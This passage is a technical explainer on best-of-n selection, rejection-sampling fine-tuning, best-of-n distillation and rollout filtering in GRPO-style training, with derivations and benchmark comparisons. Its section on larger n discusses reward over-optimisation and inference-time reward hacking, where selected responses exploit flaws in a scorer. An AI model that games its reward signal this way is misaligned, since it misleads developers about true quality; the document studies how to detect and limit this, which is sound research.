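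The formula is accurate when repeats are rare. Beirami and colleagues show that its error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. Long texts often meet this condition, unlike short answers. The win rate of n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound.

A verifier that marks responses right or wrong creates ties even between different texts. Suppose the policy solves a problem 20% of the time. All eight samples fail with probability 0.8⁸, or 17%, so best-of-8 succeeds 83% of the time. This chance that at least one of eight samples is correct is also called pass@8. Each correct response becomes about 4.2 times as likely, and the divergence from the policy is 0.92 nats, compared with 1.20 from the formula for continuous scores. As n grows, the distribution approaches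 the one that a correctness filter leaves, whose divergence from the policy is ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

When every sample for a prompt is wrong, a correctness filter leaves the prompt out of the training data, while best-of-8 still picks one of the wrong responses. If developers trained on every response best-of-8 picked, 17% of the examples would be wrong for a problem with a 20% solve rate, and 92% would be wrong for a problem with a 1% solve rate. The filter also keeps every correct response, an average of 1.6 out of eight at a 20% solve rate, whereas best-of-8 keeps just one.

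### Keeping the best and dropping the worst

When scores are continuous, the details of the selection rule matter, as three examples show. Best-of-4 keeps the highest-scoring response in each group of four. A top-quarter filter keeps every response that scores above the policy's 75th percentile for the prompt. The third rule drops only the lowest-scoring response in each group of four.

The density for the third rule follows from subtraction. Four random responses have a combined density of 4 at every quantile, and the worst of them has density 4(1 − F)³. Removing it and dividing by the three survivors gives

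(4/3)(1 − (1 − F)³)

| | Best of four | Top quarter | Drop the worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples kept | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Largest increase for any response | 4 times | 4 times | 4/3 times |
| Mean quantile | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.60 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.64 | 1.39 | 0.09 |
| Share from the original top tenth | 34% | 40% | 13% |
| Share from the original bottom tenth | 0.01% | 0% | 1.9% |

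Dropping the worst of four responses is much milder than keeping only the best. A median response survives seven times in eight when the worst is dropped, because it only has to be better than one of the other three. It is the best of the four only one time in eight. Since dropping the worst keeps three quarters of all responses and best-of-4 keeps one quarter, the first makes the median response slightly more common and the second halves its probability. If a model matched the filtered distribution perfectly after every round, five rounds of dropping the worst of four would raise the probability of the very best response about as much as one round of best-of-4.

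Keeping the best of n responses and dropping the worst of n are the same rule when n = 2. As n grows, best-of-n becomes stricter, while dropping the worst gets closer to no filtering. With groups of 16, the response that best-of-n keeps has a mean quantile of 0.94, and the responses left after dropping the worst have a mean quantile of 0.53. Best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n, and dropping the worst can multiply it by at most n/(n − 1).

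Best-of-4 and the top-quarter filter keep the same amount of data, but best-of-4 compares responses only within a group. In 32% of groups, none of the four responses reaches the policy's top quarter. Best-of-4 still keeps one response from each of these groups and the filter keeps none, so the filter has the higher mean quantile. However, the filter moves the policy further than necessary to reach that mean, because it removes every response below the cutoff and treats all those above it alike. Best-of-7 reaches the same mean quantile of 0.875 while moving the policy 1.09 nats.

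### Training a model to match its own best-of-n

Distilling best-of-n into the weights removes the need to draw n responses each time the model answers. The simplest method is to fine-tune on the selected responses with the next-token loss. Sessa and colleagues point out that this minimises D(π⁽ⁿ⁾‖π_θ), where π_θ is the model in training. As with other filtered data, this loss mainly penalises the model for giving low probability to good responses. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) tried this method on a small model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer, and found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

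Three methods from 2024 use more information than the winners alone. BOND (best-of-n distillation) adds the reverse divergence, D(π_θ‖π⁽ⁿ⁾), whose gradient has the form of a reinforcement learning update. The method samples a response from the model, estimates its quantile by comparing it with other samples, and bases the reward on that quantile. Training can therefore make low-ranked responses less likely, whereas a filter discards them before they can have this effect. In a summarisation test with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two divergences brought the model close to the best-of-8 distribution by both measures. Using only the loss on the winners gave lower reward quantiles.

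BOND also avoids choosing a large n by repeating rounds with a small n. Taking the best of n responses that are each already the best of n is the same as taking the best of n², so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, draws one response from the current model and two from a slowly updated copy. It trains on the better of the copy's two responses and penalises the current model's response if it scores below both. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1.

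BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, trains on both the best and the worst of n responses. One part of the loss raises the probability of the best response. The other part sets a target for how much more the model should favour the best over the worst than the original policy does. This target comes from the best-of-n formula, and for n = 8 it is a difference of about 18 nats in log-probability. It keeps the model from increasing this difference without limit. On a dialogue task, Gui and colleagues reported high win rates with little change in response length, which they used as a check for unintended changes.

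Variational best-of-n minimises only the reverse divergence. Before training, Amini and colleagues sample responses from the original model to estimate each score's quantile. They then run PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with the logarithm of the best-of-n probability as the reward. Because n is a parameter in the reward formula, raising it from 10 to 100 requires no more samples. In the film-review task, estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes to generate on one GPU, gave competitive results.

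In those experiments, half of the best trade-offs between win rate and divergence among the four fine-tuning methods came from variational best-of-n. Another 42% came from DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, and 4% each came from BoNBoN and ordinary PPO. On a summarisation task, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO when sampling was less random and roughly matched it otherwise, while BoNBoN did badly at higher temperatures. These results are less favourable to BoNBoN than those of Gui and colleagues, but the tasks and models were different. Actual best-of-n sampling still beat all the trained models in both tasks, so distillation saved computation but lost some quality.

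Whether selection or training works better also depends on what the model can learn. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares the two mathematically on a simplified task, generating strings of bits. Fine-tuning on good examples learns faster than selection as responses get longer, provided the model can represent the target exactly. If it can't, which method does better depends on how the model falls short.

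One round of distillation can at most match best-of-n from the starting model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers still use best-of-n when the model answers, but train the model to produce a good pool of candidates. The model learns to mix its best responses with more varied ones, and to explore more as n grows. Training a model to answer with one sample doesn't reward variety in this way.

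### When a larger n does harm

The results so far concern the score used for selection. If that score is an imperfect measure of quality, a larger n makes best-of-n more likely to pick a response that the scorer overrates. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scorer and outscores every response that doesn't. Best-of-4 picks such a response 0.4% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Dropping the worst of four raises the share of such responses among those kept only from 0.1% to 0.13%. Researchers call it over-optimisation when further gains in the score make true quality worse.

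Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the early measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against an imitation, with either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the gold reward first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the imitation model, so the researchers could predict the peak.

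Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the decline mathematically. Let ε be the scorer's root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the policy, so the mean squared error among selected responses is at most nε², and the root-mean-square error is at most √n ε. With quality measured from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.5 at n = 100. Huang and colleagues bound the loss, compared with a good reference policy, by the sum of two terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more samples are more likely to include a good response, and the other grows as √n ε. They also construct cases where the loss does grow as √n ε.

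Whether a large n does harm depends on the quality of the scorer. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-8,192 with the small model Phi-3-Mini on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. The weakest of four reward models, with 1.4 billion parameters, lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response. The other three raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%, in order of size. The weakest reward model did no clear harm on harder mathematics problems, so a safe n for one task may not be safe for another.

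The amount of data behind the scorer matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a law for the best achievable gain in true reward. It grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of human or model comparisons used to train the scorer, and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. Once K exceeds about ln M, selecting harder brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is about ln n − 1, so the useful n can grow as a power of M. The gain itself grows very slowly. By this law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

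Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. For the smallest scorer, the predicted form explained 99% of the variation in peak reward across datasets of different sizes, compared with 57% for a straight line. The trend persisted when noise changed about a third of the labels. Because Aouad and colleagues only selected from and reweighted existing samples, their experiments do not show whether training on the selected responses follows the same law.

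Gentler selection rules can limit the damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-n, which picks among the n responses at random but favours those with higher scores. Huang and colleagues propose a form of rejection sampling in which a response's weight rises linearly with its score above a threshold. The weight is capped at a level that does not depend on n, so drawing more samples does not make selection favour high scores more strongly. With the weakest reward model on GSM8K, this rule turned the 5.6% loss into a gain of 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the two best reward models, it did about as well as best-of-n. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes another way to make selection more pessimistic about doubtful scores without retraining the reward model.

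No selection rule can supply information that the scorer lacks. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves this with a scorer that gives the same top score to a set of responses, only some of which are good. No rule can use those scores to separate the good responses from the bad, and for every rule there is a case where it mostly selects bad ones.

The square-root argument also applies to a training filter if n is replaced by the largest factor by which the filter raises any response's probability. Dropping the worst of four samples can raise the scorer's typical error by at most about 15% in one round, while best-of-4 can double it.

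## Is training on the surviving samples reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning changes a policy so that its average reward rises. If a response earns 1 for passing the filter and 0 for failing, the average reward is the acceptance rate, Z. One training step on freshly sampled survivors is then an ordinary reinforcement learning step. Training on survivors resembles reinforcement learning less when developers take many steps on the same samples. When rewards are graded instead of pass/fail, training on the survivors can lower the average reward.

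### One step on fresh samples

Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. As before, f(y) is 1 if response y passes and 0 if it fails, so Z = Σ π(y | x) f(y). Since ∇π equals π ∇ ln π,

∇Z = Σ π(y | x) f(y) ∇ ln π(y | x)

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, which developers can estimate from N samples:

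(1/N) Σᵢ f(yᵢ) ∇ ln π(yᵢ | x)

Discarded responses contribute nothing to this sum. Each survivor contributes the gradient of its log-probability, and a step on the next-token loss moves the parameters in the same direction. This is the estimate used by REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992 and which underlies most reinforcement learning for language models.

The estimate has no term that pushes failures down, but it is still correct on average. Because probabilities sum to one, the average of ∇ ln π over the policy's responses is zero. Subtracting any constant b, called a baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With b = 0.5, successes get a weight of +0.5 and failures −0.5, which gives the same expected step as weights of 1 and 0.

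A baseline changes the noise in the gradient estimate. If every response's gradient has about the same size, the noise depends on the average squared weight, which is Z (the policy's success rate on the prompt) without a baseline and Z(1 − Z) with b = Z. The baseline reduces this average from 0.9 to 0.09 for a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for one it solves 10% of the time. Compared with using this baseline, filtering is therefore noisiest on easy prompts. When the policy always solves a prompt, ∇Z is zero, but training on the survivors still raises the probability of whichever correct responses were sampled.

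### Dividing by the number of survivors

The REINFORCE estimate divides by N, the number of responses sampled. Developers who average the loss over each prompt's survivors divide by the number kept instead. With enough samples, this gives

∇Z / Z = ∇ ln Z

so the update multiplies each prompt's gradient by 1/Z and follows the logarithm of the solve rate, the same goal as in Yao and colleagues' derivation.

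With only N samples per prompt, some prompts have no survivors and drop out of the update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the multiplier is then (1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ) / Z on average. The average update is therefore the gradient of pass@1 plus half of pass@2, a third of pass@3 and so on, up to 1/N of pass@N. Sampling more responses per prompt changes this objective as well as reducing the noise.

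GRPO also reweights prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that with large groups the multiplier is 1/√(Z(1 − Z)), which makes the objective 2 arcsin √Z. The last column below follows from their formula for small groups.

| Solve rate | All survivors pooled | Averaged per prompt, unlimited samples | Averaged per prompt, 8 samples | GRPO, groups of 8 |
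|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 7.7 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because the learning rate sets the overall scale. With eight samples, averaging per prompt gives the hardest prompts in the table nearly eight times the multiplier of the easiest. GRPO gives the two extremes the same multiplier.

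Researchers disagree about how much the choice matters. Davis and Recht point out that all of these objectives increase with Z, so they have the same optimum on a single prompt, and on many prompts too if the model is flexible enough. They see no reason to prefer any of them to Z itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm because ordinary supervised training maximises it. In a test on image classification, where exact supervised training is possible, REINFORCE made little progress from a low starting accuracy, while the logarithmic objective came close to supervised training given enough samples. The method also matched or beat GRPO on four mathematical benchmarks with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The method's practical version subtracts the average reward, so failures also affect the update, and the results therefore support giving hard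 prompts more weight but not discarding failures.

### A group of four

Suppose a policy generates four responses to a prompt and one is correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each of the other three −0.58. Filtering gives the correct response a weight of +1 and the others zero.

Averaged over many fresh groups for this prompt, the GRPO and filtering updates both point along ∇Z, but they differ within this one group. In a simple model that stores a separate adjustable score for every possible response and turns the scores into probabilities, GRPO raises the score of the correct response and lowers the scores of the three sampled failures. It does not change the other scores, because its four weights sum to zero. Filtering also raises the correct response's score, but it lowers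 each other response's score in proportion to its probability, so a correct response that was not sampled loses as much as an equally likely wrong one.

### Several steps on the same samples

The equivalence with REINFORCE holds only if every update uses new samples. Because generation is slow, developers usually take several steps on each batch, and after the first step the samples no longer come from the current policy. Reinforcement learning algorithms correct for this with an importance weight, the ratio π_θ / π_old, where π_θ is the policy being trained and π_old is the one that produced the sample. They often clip this ratio to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. For a token in a kept response, clipping sets the gradient to zero once training has made the token 20% more likely than it was under π_old.

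Plain rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such correction. It keeps pulling the model towards the filtered distribution of the policy that generated the samples, which makes it stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the log-probability of a good response cannot rise above zero, so the objective has an upper limit. When an old failure has a negative weight, however, its log-probability can fall without limit, and the updates can eventually ruin the model.

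The surviving samples also have to be treated as fixed data. Suppose developers instead maximised the average of f(y) ln π(y | x) over the current policy's responses, accounting for how changes to the policy affect which responses appear. The highest possible score would be zero, and a policy that always fails would achieve it. The gradient would also lower the probability of most correct responses, namely those with a probability below 1/e, or about 37%. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a step-by-step version of this gradient in proving, for a toy model, that several algorithms suppress rare correct reasoning. Its result for rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore does not directly cover the usual procedure.

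### Two lower bounds on the success rate

Repeated steps on old survivors no longer follow the current policy's gradient, but two inequalities show why they can still raise the success rate. The first comes from expectation-maximisation, the two-step method that Yao and colleagues also used. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, use it to justify ReST-EM, a version of the ReST method with pass/fail rewards. Let p be the filtered distribution of the old policy. For any new policy π_θ with success rate Z_θ, the identity for D(s‖π) given earlier implies

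ln Z_θ ≥ −D(p‖π_θ)

Sampling and filtering is the expectation step, which sets p so that the two sides of the inequality are equal at the start of the round. Fine-tuning on the survivors is the maximisation step, which lowers D(p‖π_θ) and so raises the lower bound on ln Z_θ. The bound rises even if the fit is imperfect. In the programming example, where 40% of rollouts passed, the divergence starts at 0.92 nats. If training halves it to 0.46, the new success rate is at least e^(−0.46), or 63%.

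The second inequality treats fine-tuning on curated data as a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective, a view that Qin and Springenberg (2025) set out in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the steps. The new success rate is the old policy's average of u f(y), where u is the importance weight π_θ / π_old. Since u is never less than 1 + ln u,

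Z_θ ≥ Z_old (1 + average of ln(π_θ / π_old) over the survivors)

The old policy's probabilities are fixed during training, so training can change only the survivors' log-probability under the new model. Minimizing the next-token loss is the same as maximizing this log-probability. The derivation assumes that the old policy could have produced anything the new one can.

The bound is exact at the start of training and loosens as the model moves away from its starting point. A survivor that has become ten times as likely contributes only 1 + ln 10, or about 3.3, times as much to the bound. In the programming example, the bound guarantees a success rate of 58% if the divergence is halved and 77% if the fit is perfect, although the true rate with a perfect fit would be 100%. The expectation-maximisation bound is tighter for a single prompt. Over many prompts, the two bounds correspond to different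 ways of weighting the data. Pooling all survivors raises a bound on the average of Z, while averaging within each prompt raises a bound on the average of ln Z.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by multiplying each example's loss by its importance weight, which makes fine-tuning behave more like reinforcement learning. Their method clips the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, according to *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

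Both bounds concern the training prompts and assume plenty of samples. Singh and colleagues tested ReST-EM with limited samples and on new problems, using Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 problems in the MATH benchmark and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems, kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem, and restarted training from the original model in every round. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily. On new mathematics problems, most of the gain came in the first round and later gains were small. On new programming problems, accuracy fell in the second round. They suspect overfitting, which would be worse with fewer problems.

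In mathematics, resampling from the improved model did work better than drawing more samples from the old one. Three rounds took the larger PaLM 2 model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached 40.3%.

### How the methods compare in practice

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known comparison in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems, using 1,024 prompts per iteration and four responses per prompt. RAFT applied rejection-sampling fine-tuning to samples from the current policy, and RAFT++ added importance weights and clipping. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO also trained on incorrect responses. The researchers tuned each algorithm's settings, then measured accuracy over 16 responses per problem on three benchmarks.

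| Method | Trains on failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Filtering accounts for most of GRPO's improvement. On the Qwen model, RAFT gained 28.7 points over the starting model and GRPO gained 32.7. RAFT++, which adds importance weights and clipping to RAFT, came within 0.2 points of GRPO, a difference too small to rank them. Clipping was essential, since adding importance weights alone did worse than plain RAFT.

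In this experiment, REINFORCE finished 2.2 points behind RAFT++ on Qwen and 3.4 behind on Llama, even though its expected gradient on fresh samples points in the same direction as the filter's. REINFORCE used rewards of +1 and −1, which are the filter's rewards of 1 and 0 minus a baseline of 0.5, multiplied by two. Xiong and colleagues traced much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to prompts whose responses were all wrong. REINFORCE makes those responses less likely, while GRPO ignores them.

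RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but after about 100 iterations its progress slowed and GRPO overtook it. The researchers attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy. Raising the upper clipping limit kept entropy higher and improved RAFT++ late in training.

The closest later comparisons are smaller. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO reduces to repeated filtering and fine-tuning when the reward depends only on the final answer and is shared equally across tokens. Their simplified method performed about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. This supports the view that GRPO is a weighted form of the next-token loss, but it doesn't show that wrong responses can be discarded, because the simplified method also trains on them, with a negative weight.

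*Is it RL or Data?* found that GRPO clearly outperformed rejection-sampling fine-tuning when training Qwen3-4B on counting problems, with at most 100 prompts. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drew 192 responses per prompt from the original model before training began. GRPO used the same prompts but drew fresh samples at each of its 300 steps. The original model answered 67.3% of test problems correctly. Accuracy after rejection-sampling fine-tuning was between 65.9% and 69.6%, depending on the prompts, and accuracy after GRPO was between 74.3% and 78.8%, even though only rejection-sampling fine-tuning had its settings tuned.

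Part of the difference came from stale samples. On a subset of 73 prompts, GRPO led by 10.9 points, and three rounds of filtering with new samples recovered 3.2 of them, only slightly more than the 2.3 points by which scores could change between machines. The weighting of prompts may explain more. The filter pooled all its survivors. On the set of easy, medium and hard prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 survivors came from hard prompts, whereas 85% of GRPO's improvement over the original model was on hard test problems. The study did not test filtering with equal weight per prompt or new samples at every step, so it does not contradict Xiong and colleagues, whose filter sampled from the current policy throughout.

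### When imitating successes improves the policy

When the model writes a single response and the verifier always gives the same verdict on a given response, improvement is guaranteed if the model fits the survivors exactly, because every survivor passes. Agents are harder to analyse because a run can succeed by luck, such as when a web page happens to load in time or an unreliable test happens to pass. The new policy can copy the actions of a lucky run, but the same actions may fail next time.

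With pass/fail outcomes, luck does not break the guarantee. At some point in a run, let Q(a) be the chance of eventual success if the agent takes action a and then follows the old policy, and let V be the average of Q over the actions the old policy might take. Among successful runs, action a is Q(a)/V times as common as before. If the agent chooses its next action in those new proportions, its chance of success is

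(average of Q²) / V

ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, an undated technical note, shows that this is never below V, because the average of Q² minus V² is the variance of Q, which cannot be negative. A standard theorem extends the result to whole runs.

The improvement can be tiny. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example with two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A policy that picks each equally often succeeds 50% of the time. After one exact round of filtering, it picks the better action 50.5% of the time and succeeds 50.005% of the time, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. If the actions had instead succeeded 20% and 80% of the time, one round would have raised success from 50% to 68%.

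Russo proves that the relative gain at each decision, before counting better choices later in the run, equals the variance of Q divided by V². This gain also equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, a measure of difference that grows sharply when rare actions become common. Developers can therefore estimate this gain by comparing the two models on the successful runs they already have. Exact filtering on pass/fail outcomes never lowers the success rate, and when it fails to help, the policy hardly changes.

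Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that under mild conditions, repeated exact rounds converge to the best policy built from actions the starting policy sometimes takes. Actions that start with zero probability stay at zero. Convergence can be slow when actions are nearly equally good. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505/0.495, so reaching 99% probability takes about 230 rounds.

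The guarantee fails when rewards are graded and the filter keeps runs above a threshold. The ml-notes article describes a choice between a safe action that always earns 0.1 and a gamble that earns +1 or −1 with equal chance. A policy that picks each half the time averages 0.05. If the filter keeps only rewards above 0.1, every survivor is a winning gamble, so the new policy always gambles and averages zero. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) uses a similar gambling example to show that more data does not fix this problem for models trained to imitate high-scoring runs. The filter raised the chance of passing the threshold but lowered the average reward, which is what the developers cared about.

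A threshold can also favour a safe action over one with a higher average reward. In another example from ml-notes, one action always earns 1, and another earns 100 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Keeping only the runs with a positive reward favours the first action, and the average reward falls from 5.5 to 1.8.

A related family of methods labels each run with the outcome it reached and trains the model to imitate the run when asked for that outcome. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that these methods do not necessarily improve the policy either, though a simple change guarantees improvement under some assumptions. The pass/fail proof above applies to a filter that judges all runs by the same test.

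Luck can push relative filters toward either risky or safe actions. In the choice between the safe 0.1 and the gamble, keeping the best of four runs selects a gamble 69% of the time, and a policy trained to match the selected runs would see its average reward fall from 0.05 to 0.03. Dropping the worst of four mostly removes losing gambles, which raises the safe action's share from 50% to 56% and the average reward slightly, to 0.056. But the filter would remove the same runs if the reward for a winning gamble were 1.5, which would make gambling the better action on average. The average reward would then fall from 0.175 to 0.166, because dropping the worst runs penalises an action for its bad luck without giving it full credit for its good luck.

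## What changes when rollouts are dropped inside a reinforcement learning run?

A rollout discarded during a reinforcement learning run may still have a direct effect on the model, unlike one discarded in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group, so a rollout that developers drop after calculating the average still affects the update from the others.

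### The group baseline

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt. Two are correct and earn a reward of 1. The other two reach the length limit before giving an answer and earn 0. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Developers can keep the over-long responses, mask them (leave their tokens out of the loss) or remove them from the group.

| Treatment of the over-long responses | Advantages of the correct responses | Advantages of the over-long responses |
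|---|---|---|
| Keep them as failures | +1, +1 | −1, −1 |
| Mask them after computing the baseline | +1, +1 | None |
| Remove them before computing the baseline | 0, 0 | None |

Masking failed rollouts after computing the baseline gives the same weights as filtering. But if the failures are removed before the baseline is computed, the two remaining rewards are equal, so GRPO gives both rollouts zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

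The order matters even more when the dropped rollouts scored above average. If developers mask the two correct responses after computing the baseline, only the two failures remain, each with an advantage of −1. The update makes those failures less likely and other responses more likely, including ones similar to the dropped responses. This can happen when a monitor drops rollouts that earned a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

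When developers compute the baseline from the kept rollouts only, a short formula gives the pressure on any trait, such as length or the use of a particular method. With pass/fail rewards, the advantages of all the kept rollouts that have the trait add up to

m σ (s₊ − s₋)

Here m is the number of rollouts kept, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and s₊ and s₋ are the trait's shares among the kept successes and the kept failures. The update favours the trait when it is more common among the successes than among the failures, and works against it when the reverse is true. If a filter removes every rollout with the trait, both shares are zero and the update puts no pressure on the trait.

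### Dropping whole prompts

In GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward doesn't contribute to the update, but generating those rollouts still takes compute. As training continues and the model solves more prompts on every attempt, fewer prompts in each batch contribute, and the update becomes noisier. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses this with dynamic sampling. It discards prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong and samples new ones until the batch is full.

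Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, call a similar rule "rejection sampling", although it rejects prompts and keeps even the wrong responses to the prompts that remain.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with 512 prompts per batch and 16 responses per prompt, adding their techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling, added last, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any single technique. The test has only 30 problems, so eight points equal two to three problems, though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts. Training also converged in less time despite the extra sampling, because it needed fewer steps.

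*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that dynamic sampling concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty. With 16 responses, a prompt that the policy solves half the time almost always produces both successes and failures. A prompt with a 10% solve rate does so 81% of the time, and one with a 1% solve rate only 15% of the time. Ordinary GRPO with the same group size also learns nothing in the other 85% of cases, so dynamic sampling inherits this bias from GRPO. To reduce it, *Reinforce-Ada* draws more responses to hard prompts, which developers can combine with dynamic sampling.

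Refilling batches takes much more sampling once a model reliably solves most of its training problems. During training for *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with the help of code, the share of problems in a batch that the model solved on every attempt eventually passed 70%. Filling a batch with useful problems would then have required sampling more than three times as many problems as the batch holds. The developers instead paused training, sampled eight responses to each of their 42,000 problems, and removed those the model solved all eight times. They continued training on the remaining 17,300.

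Uniform groups waste computation, and in an algorithm without a group baseline they also affect the updates. REINFORCE, for example, trains on prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong. Xiong and colleagues removed different prompts from REINFORCE training on Llama-3.2-3B. Removing all-wrong prompts greatly improved the training reward, while removing all-correct prompts helped little. Removing both, a version they named Reinforce-Rej, did slightly better still and kept entropy more stable. Reinforce-Rej's average accuracy was 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on Llama, each 0.1 points above GRPO.

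One of their results is hard to reconcile with their view that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose responses are all wrong. Subtracting each prompt's average reward also gives zero weight to groups of responses that are all right or all wrong, yet that version did not improve the reward and drifted further from the original model. The weights on groups with both right and wrong responses must therefore matter too.

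### Keeping the widest spread of rewards

Developers may also drop rollouts to save memory. A GPU can generate many rollouts in parallel, but training on them takes much more memory. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (Xu, Savani and colleagues, 2025) proposes PODS (Policy Optimization with Down-Sampling), which generates a large group of rollouts and trains on the subset whose rewards have the highest variance. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and there is room for two rollouts, PODS keeps those with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. With pass/fail rewards, it keeps equal numbers of successes and failures where possible.

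In six settings, using models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and chemistry questions, PODS reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast. In most of the single-GPU tests, it generated 64 responses per prompt and trained on 16. Generating 256 responses took too long to be worthwhile, but training on as few as eight of 64 changed little.

Keeping the highest-scoring rollouts instead gave worse results, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the loss of negative feedback. Another possible explanation is that they compute the baseline from only the kept rollouts. If at least 16 of the 64 responses earn the maximum reward, all 16 kept responses have the same reward and an advantage of zero. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning would give those responses a weight of +1, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether that method works.

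Xu and colleagues also tried computing the baseline from the full group before dropping rollouts, and accuracy was lower. To see why, suppose 58 of 64 responses are correct. The rule keeps all six failures and ten of the successes. With a baseline from the full group, each success has an advantage of +0.32 and each failure has −3.11. These advantages balance over all 64 responses, but over the 16 that remain they add up to about −15. The update mostly pushes the model away from six responses without favouring any alternative. Recomputing the baseline from the 16 kept responses gives each success +0.77 and each failure −1.29, and these balance.

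Xu and colleagues caution that PODS changes the distribution of the training rollouts, so the model no longer trains strictly on what the current policy produces. The distortion is mild with pass/fail rewards. If the kept successes and the kept failures are each chosen at random, the average update for a prompt still points in the direction that raises its solve rate. Only the step size changes, growing most for very easy and very hard prompts. This isn't guaranteed with graded rewards, because PODS systematically leaves out middling responses.

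### Filtering by a second criterion

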